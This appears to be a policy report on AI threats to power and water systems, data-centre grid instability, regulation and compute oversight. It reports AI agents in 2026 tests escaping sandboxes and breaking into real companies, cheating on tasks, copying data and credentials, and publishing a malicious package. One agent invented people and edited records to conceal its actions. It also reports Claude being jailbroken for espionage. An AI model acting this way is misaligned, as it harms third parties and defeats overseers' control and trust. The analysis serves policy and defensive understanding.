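In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude in espionage attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to take part by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

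The attackers got into only a small number of the organisations. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to test its account.

If AI does 80 to 90 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Staffing would then limit large attacks less, but only if the decisions left to people don't take longer as the number of targets grows.

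But a spy only has to copy data from an office network and leave everything running, while a saboteur still has to get through the control network and cause a lasting outage. Anthropic's case shows that AI can do much of the work of getting in and finding information, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI can cause an outage. Access gained for spying can still be useful for sabotage later, which is why intrusions at utilities worry governments even when nothing breaks.

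### What the small scale of past attacks proves

Sceptics argue that AI has so far made familiar attacks somewhat easier but has not produced a new kind of disaster. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at the French security company Orange Cyberdefense, told the Financial Times that none of the extortion cases the team had analysed was a fully automated attack directed by AI. Robert Lee takes a similar view when he complains that talk of autonomous catastrophe distracts from present attacks.

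Orange Cyberdefense's figures support this reading more strongly than Adevărul points out. It counted about 1,500 extortion cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Cases grew by an average of 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. If the 2026 pace continues to December, this year's growth will be about 41 per cent, close to a trend that started before criminals had capable AI models.

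The finding has limits, though. An attack like the one Anthropic described would not count as fully automated, because people made a handful of decisions. Extortion cases are also weak evidence of what states can do. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop one of the 2017 worms, pointed out that criminals have no reason to invest in advanced methods while tricking people into giving up their passwords still works. States, however, build capabilities for future use, and outsiders see only the ones that states have used.

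Lee expects people to die in attacks on operational technology. The groups that attacked Ukraine have collected years of data on how such systems work, and Lee thinks that feeding it into an AI model would let them attack on a larger scale. This is a serious reason not to treat past attacks as the limit of what is possible, because these groups already have some of the private knowledge about plants that other attackers lack.

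AI capabilities are also changing faster than attacks accumulate. Models failed to finish AISI's simulated control system in April 2026 but finished it in May, whereas years separated the successful attacks on Ukraine's grid. Most of the recorded attacks were planned without AI, so the record can't show what the same attackers could do with it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks a reasonable worst case is an attack that makes some use of AI, gets out of control and spreads around the world, like a much stronger version of the 2017 worms.

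AI can speed up research and script-writing, but it can't stop a crew from driving to a substation and closing a breaker. So far attackers have rarely delayed recovery by damaging equipment or keeping operators locked out. Past attacks, especially those in Ukraine, are a better guide to how recovery limits an attack than to the other obstacles attackers face.

Some outages that people have blamed on hackers don't belong in a record of attacks. Iran has been accused of causing a blackout that covered most of Turkey in 2015, but European grid operators traced it to heavy power flows on a network with several important lines out of service. In November 2026, failures hit American banks and air travel during the Iranian campaign. US officials attributed them to maintenance and technical changes and said there was no sign of an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have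 targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

### Fear of retaliation

Fear of retaliation may also have kept attacks small. GovAI thinks this fear does much to restrain the most capable states outside wartime. A government planning to black out another country has to consider that the victim might identify it and retaliate against its economy, armed forces or power grid. Chinese hackers appear to have kept their access to American networks without using it to cause outages, which fits this explanation but would also fit a plan to save that access for a war over Taiwan.

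The Washington Free Beacon opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* argues that the United States can deter both China and Russia. Its main example is a leak during Donald Trump's first term, which revealed that American military hackers had got into the Russian grid. The column treats the leak as a deliberate and successful threat, but Trump publicly denounced the newspaper that printed the story, so it is hard to tell what message Moscow took from it. Successful deterrence also generally leaves little evidence, because no attack takes place.

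Russia has been trying to destroy Ukraine's power supply since 2022, and fear of retaliation has not stopped it from firing missiles at power stations. If that fear were the main limit on cyberattacks, Russia should also have caused huge blackouts there by hacking, but none have been disclosed. Practical difficulty therefore explains a good part of the lack of such attacks, and missiles are probably a more dependable way to keep the power off. Deterrence better explains the lack of such cyberattacks on countries that are not at war.

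Iran already faces American and Israeli attacks, so it has less to lose from retaliation. In June, US officials expected its hacking to continue even after a preliminary peace deal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*). The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had been localised and done little damage (Report, 2026, *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). If Iran was behind the French attack, limited ability seems a likelier reason than restraint for how little damage Iran has done, because a government anxious to avoid escalation would be unlikely to risk setting fire to supermarkets.

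Retaliation also requires knowing who was responsible. France took four weeks to accuse Iran, and a week after the first reports, American officials still had not determined who attacked the water systems. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that groups aligned with Iran have recently become quieter about what they do. Attribution will become even harder if AI makes it easier to copy another group's methods, or gives more groups the skills that once suggested an attack came from one of a few states.

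Most criminals, by contrast, hold back because they want to be paid. A long blackout could leave a victim unable to pay and bring much more police attention than an ordinary extortion case. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the gang responsible said it only wanted money, and American investigators recovered about half of the ransom. But a gang can disappear and return under another name, and it has no power grid that the victim could attack in return. It can also cause an outage by accident, as happened at Colonial, which went six days without deliveries.

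Terrorists have even less to fear from retaliation. They may want attention more than money, and some would welcome a violent response because it could bring them recruits. No terrorist group is publicly known to have caused a major blackout by hacking, probably because such groups have lacked the skills and found bombs and guns easier to use. Lee told the Financial Times that capabilities that only intelligence services and armed forces once had are now available to many more groups, including criminals. If AI gives terrorists enough skill to attack a small utility, the threat of retaliation will do little to deter them.

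## Disruption without an attacker: runaway agents and faulty AI

Fear of retaliation can't prevent an outage that nobody intends. An AI agent working on some other task might cause one by breaking into a poorly protected utility and disturbing its equipment. A utility's own AI might also cause an outage by failing, perhaps at many utilities at once if they rely on the same model. AI agents broke into several real companies in 2026 without being told to, so there is direct evidence about runaway agents. There is less evidence about faulty AI in control rooms, and most of it comes from failures of ordinary software.

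### How an agent could cause an outage by accident

Paul Nakasone warned Axios that, after breaking into systems behind food or water supplies, a state could lose control of its AI agent, which could then cause an outage by accident. Chinese hackers have spent years inside American utilities without causing an outage, but an agent working for them might be more likely to cause one.

The same accident could happen without a hostile state. Suppose a company gives an agent a hard task, and the agent searches the internet for a login, a file or a server that would help. It finds a water company's old controller, protected by a weak password. The task has nothing to do with water, but the agent might change a setting while exploring, or send so much traffic that the controller stops responding.

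### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The main cases all came from tests of models' hacking skills.

| Test | What the models reached | Who noticed | Known harm | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Parts of Hugging Face's systems and a few accounts on other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Agents copied private data, code and passwords | Agents tried to cheat on a test with some apparently impossible tasks |
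| Anthropic, four incidents disclosed July to September | Several companies' systems | Anthropic, searching old records | Models copied data and logins, and deleted some records | A setup error; later also biased reasoning and recklessness |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | A public software project and people connected with it | AISI's security monitoring | None found | Persistence on hard or wrongly described tasks, with open internet access |
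| Meta, disclosed August | One company | No public account | Changes to the company's internal systems, according to one source | A setup error |
| Google, May | Three companies | No public account | None, according to Google | A setup error; the model took real sites for part of the test |

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agents used and had reported the case to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

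OpenAI had been testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, and the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. In its later technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI attributes the cheating to these unsolved tasks, the persistence it had trained into the main model, and messages between agents that drew others in.

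Those messages are relevant to GovAI's argument that coordination is the main obstacle to a national blackout. Agents in separate test runs shared tools and stolen logins, although nobody had told them to work together. But they worked together mainly against one company, which caught them within days, and they didn't have to stay hidden in a hundred places for months, as attackers planning a national blackout would.

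An earlier event at OpenAI is closer to Nakasone's scenario. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy activity knocked an internal OpenAI service offline. The agents had been using the service to exchange messages, so they had nothing to gain from the outage. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way to the internet.

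### What Anthropic learned about its models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins mainly to an operational failure. The models were told to attack a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a setup error in the tests, which Irregular built, gave them access.

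In one case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. It then used a security company's login details to get into that company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

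In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew much of its first explanation. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and acted recklessly to finish the task. The best evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen during the incident, and the copies classified 79 per cent of these pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1 per cent that way.

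Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. At one point in the run, these hints raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon that route every time. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time three steps later.

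These results are worrying for utilities because a real waterworks, seen through its control software, may look much like the simulated plants that researchers build for tests. An agent that believes it is in an exercise might therefore mistake a real pump for a simulated one and operate it despite a general instruction not to touch real equipment. Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's recreation of the incident, taking severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the recreation really was a simulation.

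### The cases at AISI, Meta and Google

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

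In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press for approval, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says some of the tasks wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

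The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison fits an agent that fulfils a request in a way its owner would never have approved, but it leaves out the deception. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's conduct in AISI's test to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

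Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, whereas in OpenAI's case an agent exploited an unknown software flaw. One source told Mann that Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Irregular said this was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

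Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in September. Until then, Google had been one of the few big developers not known to have had such a lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Irregular had told the affected developers about the fault in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

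Google told the Wall Street Journal that the model had stopped each time it realised it was in a real service. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google therefore saw no misalignment and no need to tell the public. Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt Google's conclusion. Anthropic had also been reassured by a model that stopped by itself, but when it replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack. Google's model could also have stopped all three times partly by luck.

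### Whether these were near-misses

Lawmakers responded to the incidents with bills. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, urged utilities and other infrastructure operators to treat the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as near-misses.

Safety engineers usually use "near-miss" for an event that could easily have caused an accident but didn't, through luck or because the last safeguard held. The term fits AISI's case well, because a person rejected the malicious code and AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several instances. It is too mild for Hugging Face, which suffered a break-in. It is too strong for power and water, because none of the developers or testers has reported that a model reached a utility's control system, and nobody has linked a power or water outage to these cases. But most of the victims remain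 unnamed, so a utility's office network could be among them.

Simonovich also contrasts the minutes an AI needs to exploit a weakness with the months infrastructure companies take to discover and recover from an attack. The test incidents took longer than minutes. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. A recovery that takes months also needn't mean months without service. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, customers had power again long before the companies had all their remote controls back.

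Simonovich's practical point is stronger. Claude mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and many small utilities are vulnerable to them. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet, even though it has far more security staff than a town's water company.

Everyday agents are much less likely to attack outside systems. Anthropic's first search found about one such run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI, where every agent had internet access and a hacking task. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for public products could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. These measures help little with unreleased models under test, or with open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards.

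If an agent disrupted a water utility, the outage would probably be small, because the agent would have no reason to keep the water off and staff could often switch to manual control. A persistent agent might still obstruct repairs if it needed the access that staff were trying to close. Power grids are harder to disrupt by accident because they have spare capacity.

Nakasone's version could have worse consequences, because the victim might mistake the accident for an act of war. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised only on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Both companies wanted to find out what had happened, and OpenAI was willing to admit responsibility. A government whose secret AI agent had just shut down a rival's water supply might not be willing to admit it, and the rival might not believe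 it was an accident.

### When a utility's own AI fails

Utilities use AI to balance loads and spot unusual behaviour on the grid, and transport operators use it to manage traffic, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published on 3 December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which led to security problems they still have. It says the stakes are higher now. When a bank's AI fails, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

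They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. This may be their most important point, because recovery from the attacks on Ukraine and on American water systems depended heavily on people who could run the equipment by hand. If a utility lets those skills go, a short outage would last longer, whether an attacker or a software fault caused it.

The damage a faulty model could do depends on what it controls. If it forecasts too little demand, operators will schedule too few generators and have to use their reserves. If it recommends a bad switching action, a person can still refuse. If it operates breakers directly, only protective relays and the grid's spare capacity can protect customers from its errors. The grid operators in the survey CSIS cited mostly keep AI in an advisory role, so direct control, the most dangerous of these arrangements,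 is still uncommon.

A model that stops working is easier to deal with than one that keeps giving plausible wrong answers. Unnoticed failures are already dangerous in ordinary software. The official inquiry into the 2003 blackout found that the alarm software in the Ohio utility's control room stopped working at about 14:14, some 50 minutes before the utility's lines began to fail. The operators did not know this and took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. AI could make such failures harder to spot. *AI Guardrails #4*, by the water-utility consultancy West Yost, warns that ordinary security monitoring doesn't register the errors of an AI agent with authorised access.

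Doing without AI also has drawbacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2024 that AI can give operators better tools for detecting attacks. AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but relying on someone else's model also proved risky. When staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own servers.

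### The same fault in many places

One utility's bad forecast is a local problem, and neighbours can usually help. If many utilities use the same model, they may all err in the same direction. Suppose 25 utilities each typically misjudge demand by 100 megawatts. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical total is 100 times the square root of 25, or 500 megawatts. If all 25 make the same error, the total is 2,500 megawatts. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between any two utilities' errors would raise the typical total from 500 to about 1,200 megawatts. Neighbouring utilities' errors are never fully independent because they share the same weather, and a shared model would make them more correlated.

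The best-known failure of this kind came from a faulty software update, not a faulty AI model. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Many services stopped at once because the machines included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines one by one, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, more than half of GovAI's lower threshold for a grid attack.

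The CrowdStrike outage was caused by a mismatch between a data file and the program that read it. The company's checking software missed the error, and it sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. Power grids kept running, partly because the computers that control them are usually separate from office machines and often run different software. If utilities connect both to the same AI service, they will lose some of that protection.

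If a faulty AI model runs in the provider's data centre, the provider can restore the previous version for everyone at once, which CrowdStrike couldn't do for machines that had already crashed. But a subtle error is harder to notice than a crash, and users might miss it for weeks.

A smaller version of this problem occurred in the AI companies' own tests, when one contractor's faulty setup let models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reach the internet. In an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, Carnegie co-author Kolasky called for stress tests to make sure one component's failure doesn't bring down a whole system.

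Pendleton and colleagues add that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. After a total blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid island by island while data centres run on backup generators and telephone networks on batteries. If their restoration software relied on a distant AI model, they could lose access to the model while they were still restoring power.

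## Data centres as a risk to the grid they draw on

In a blackout, data centres run on their own backup power. Many also switch to it after a dip in voltage that lasts less than a tenth of a second, and if enough of them do so together, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand. This has happened in Virginia at least three times since 2024. The grid kept running each time, but the latest drop in demand was two and a half times as large as the first.

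### Why a sudden drop in demand is a problem

Grid operators have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but much less for the sudden loss of a large group of customers. When demand drops suddenly, frequency and voltage rise, and generators have to reduce their output. POWER Magazine points out that generators already running at their minimum can't reduce output further. If voltage goes too high, generators may disconnect, as they did in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

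Rapid swings in demand are a different problem. When developers train a large model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. If these swings match a frequency at which the grid naturally oscillates, each one adds to the last. Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer NVIDIA warned in August 2025 that this could physically damage grid equipment, according to The Hacker News' *New Bit2Watt Attack Could Let Cloud Tenants Disrupt Power Grids* (2026).

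### The losses in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic controls disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, as they normally do in case a fault has cleared. This caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, according to NERC's official review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

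Data centres protect their computers from such dips with batteries or flywheels that take over instantly. Battery systems usually return to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. On that evening the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, and the utility's own equipment had disconnected none of it.

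The grid handled this fairly easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. NERC found no significant operating problem, but it warned that the risk could grow quickly as data centres multiply, and that reconnecting so much load carelessly could cause a second disturbance.

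A loss of similar size followed in February 2025, and a much larger one at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, reports that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected after another line failed. This raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. Demand across PJM's region fell by 3.8 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. (That drop is slightly smaller than the total load disconnected, perhaps because some had already returned.) Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes that the rules allow.

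The second wave is the most worrying part because it resembles the chain of disconnections that blacked out Spain and Portugal. In Virginia the process stopped after one round, but it might go further with more data centres in the same area. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32,000 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, and expects data centres to account for 30,000 of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

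Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. Their owners have a reason to disconnect early, because staying connected through a voltage dip puts expensive computers at some risk, and the owners don't pay for the problem that disconnecting causes the grid. Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect too readily, and PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. A similar remedy for data centres, known as a ride-through requirement, would set how deep and how long a dip they must tolerate before disconnecting.

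### Whether a cloud customer could do it deliberately

In July 2026, the press reported that hackers might be able to shut down power grids through cloud computing services. The reports were based on *Bit2Watt*, a study by three researchers at Zhejiang University in China (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026). The study assumes that the attacker is an ordinary customer who rents chips and does not break into any system. *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) instead describes the method as hijacking cloud accounts. Stolen accounts would also work, since the attack needs only the access that any customer has.

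Ji and colleagues measured six types of graphics chip and found that a customer's program could make a chip's power use rise and fall very quickly. They then simulated a local grid with a load of one megawatt, about a quarter of it from such chips. They varied the share of supply from solar panels and similar sources, whose electronics can amplify fast disturbances. With 90 per cent of supply from these sources and 1,000 chips under the attacker's control, distortion of the current reached 46.8 per cent, compared with a recommended limit of 13 per cent. The simulated grid also became unstable, with oscillations growing instead of dying away.

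These results assume that all 1,000 chips change their power use at exactly the same moment. The researchers call this a worst case and say that aligning the chips perfectly is still difficult. In one of their calculations, small timing errors weakened the effect by about a fifth, though an attacker could make up for that by using more chips.

They also ran physical tests on a laboratory grid that drew about 8 kilowatts and included six graphics chips, household appliances and a simulated solar supply. The computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, but the backup power unit turned part of it into slower distortion that reached the grid connection. The researchers did not attack any working data centre or public grid.

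In the study's most alarming simulation, of a network resembling Europe's transmission grid, a local disturbance equal to 2 per cent of total load set off a cascade that cut off about 81 per cent of demand. Continental Europe uses very roughly 300,000 megawatts, so 2 per cent would be about 6,000 megawatts. At 250 watts per chip, as in the one-megawatt simulation, an attacker would need 24 million chips, or several million of the higher-power ones in new data centres, which is too many to rent unnoticed. The result also fits poorly with what happened in Virginia, where PJM lost 3.8 per cent of its load without a cascade, although PJM belongs to a much larger grid that helped absorb the shock.

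An attacker might need to cause only a small disturbance, because data centres that disconnect too readily can make it larger. *Bit2Watt* doesn't test this possibility. The possibility is another reason for ride-through rules, which would help whether the first disturbance was an accident or an attack.

*Rented Oscillations* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to data centres that many customers share. There are far more of these than giant AI sites, and their demand looks steadier. Earlier proposals for attacks that manipulate electricity demand required hackers to take over huge numbers of appliances, such as air conditioners, whereas a cloud customer can pay for control of a large load.

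If this worked, attackers would not need to break into dozens or hundreds of well-defended sites, which GovAI considers the decisive obstacle to causing a national blackout. But it would do little to keep the power off afterwards. A cloud provider could close the account, and a grid operator could disconnect the data centre, once they had found the source, though that might take a while. According to The Hacker News, different companies run the computers and the grid, and neither side's tools monitor the other. Standard monitoring in data centres is also too slow to register the fastest swings, though large cloud providers may have better tools than the simple detector in the study. Batteries, filters and similar equipment inside the data centre could smooth out much of the fluctuation, whatever its cause.

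### American rules for large loads

NERC began by issuing a Level 2 alert in September 2025 to find out how well prepared the industry was. In April 2026 its board voted for a Level 3 alert, the most urgent kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) gave 4 May as the planned date of issue. The alert went to the companies that own, plan and operate the grid. According to NERC's board papers (2026), these companies have to report on changes to the way they model, study, monitor and protect connections to data centres. Data centres received no instructions because they are not yet subject to NERC's standards.

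That will probably change in 2027. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The law already gives FERC authority over all users of the high-voltage grid, but this may be the first time it has considered imposing such standards directly on a category of electricity customers, according to The National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026).

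NERC's draft of April 2026 covered sites that use at least 20 megawatts and connect at 60 kilovolts or more, as Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes. In August NERC raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. The higher thresholds exempt many small operators, but thirty data centres just below 50 megawatts could together drop as much load as Virginia lost in 2024, and none would have to register.

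The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The three new standards cover connection studies and modelling data; communication during operation; and coordinating protective equipment and recording disturbances. The first phase concentrates on procedures and leaves out technical details that are still evolving, according to a NERC presentation published by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026).

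The ride-through requirement is one of the things NERC has left for later, and PJM expects it in 2027. Until then, a data centre could follow all three standards and still disconnect as readily as those in Virginia did. PJM therefore filed its own proposed rules with FERC on 16 November to keep large computational loads connected during disturbances.

FERC is separately changing how large customers connect to the grid. In June it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules, and all six have now filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals mostly concern how fast a project gets connected, who pays for new lines, and when a customer must cut its demand.

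### The British bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill treats a data centre mainly as a service that hackers might disrupt. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A 1-megawatt site is far too small to disrupt a national grid, but its failure could stop computers at a hospital or bank.

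Operators would have to manage security risks, notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours, and send a full report within 72 hours. They would also have to tell any customers the incident was likely to harm. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bill also covers large load controllers, which are companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from smart appliances such as car chargers and heat pumps. A hacker who took over one of these companies could switch all those appliances on or off together. A cloud customer who manipulated the power demand of rented chips would probably not count as a load controller, so the bill would cover that kind of attack only through the data centre's general duty to manage risks.

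| Measure | Who it covers | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | Grid companies that serve or expect data centres | Improve studies, monitoring and protection, and report back | In force since May 2026 |
| NERC's first standards | Data centres of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kV or more | Share data and coordinate protective equipment | With FERC since November 2026 |
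| PJM's ride-through rules | Large computational loads in PJM's region | Stay connected during routine disturbances | With FERC since 16 November 2026 |
| Regional connection rules | Varies; in PJM, 50 MW or more at one location | Follow new procedures for studies, costs and cuts in demand | With FERC; PJM wants its first changes to start on 16 March 2027 |
| UK bill | Data centres of 1 MW or more (10 MW for a company's own use); load controllers of 300 MW or more | Manage security risks and report incidents | Passed second reading in January 2026; many duties need further regulations |

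### Why a compliant data centre can run a dangerous model

NERC defines a computational load by the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment. A cryptocurrency mine and an AI laboratory therefore have the same duties if they draw the same power. The standards apply regardless of what the servers compute, and using a model to write malicious code takes no more electricity than using one to summarise contracts.

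A data centre's size is also a poor guide to this danger. A server with eight chips, enough to run many large models, draws roughly 10 kilowatts, one five-thousandth of NERC's threshold. An attacker could run a capable model in a building too small for any of these rules to cover, including the British ones.

The British duties apply to the security of the data centre's own systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the main harm fell outside the data centre where the agents were running. That data centre could have worked normally throughout, with no power failure or intrusion. Under rules like those in the bill, the break-in might count as an incident for Hugging Face's suppliers, but the operator of the data centre that housed the agents would not necessarily have anything to report.

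Some of the duties make a dangerous model harder to stop, because they are meant to keep data centres running through disturbances and attacks. A power to order a shutdown would have to come from elsewhere, such as the amendment that some British politicians want to add to the same bill. The grid problem is also a weak argument for halting data-centre construction, because better settings and batteries would probably fix much of it.

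The rules still have some side benefits for AI safety. Good security makes it harder for thieves to copy a model's parameters, and NERC's register would give American officials a list of large computing sites and their owners and operators. Officials would need different powers to learn which models run there and who is using them.

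## The argument for oversight of compute, and its limits

Advocates of compute oversight want governments to know what runs in the largest data centres, at least when a powerful model is being trained there. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case at length. Its 19 authors, who include researchers from OpenAI and GovAI and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, disagree about which measures would be wise. The paper covers AI in general, not attacks on power and water specifically.

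Applied to outages, the argument has four steps:

1. AI models that could help black out a region, or do so by themselves, come from training runs that use a very large amount of compute.
2. Compute on that scale is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and only a few suppliers make it.
3. Governments that oversee compute can therefore see dangerous models being built, influence who builds them, and stop them if necessary.
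4. Doing so would prevent outages that would otherwise happen.

Sastry and colleagues argue for the first three in general terms. Protecting power and water this way also requires the last one.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. It is excludable because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data, software or a trained model. It is quantifiable because developers can count arithmetic operations. The supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

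### Where the premises hold

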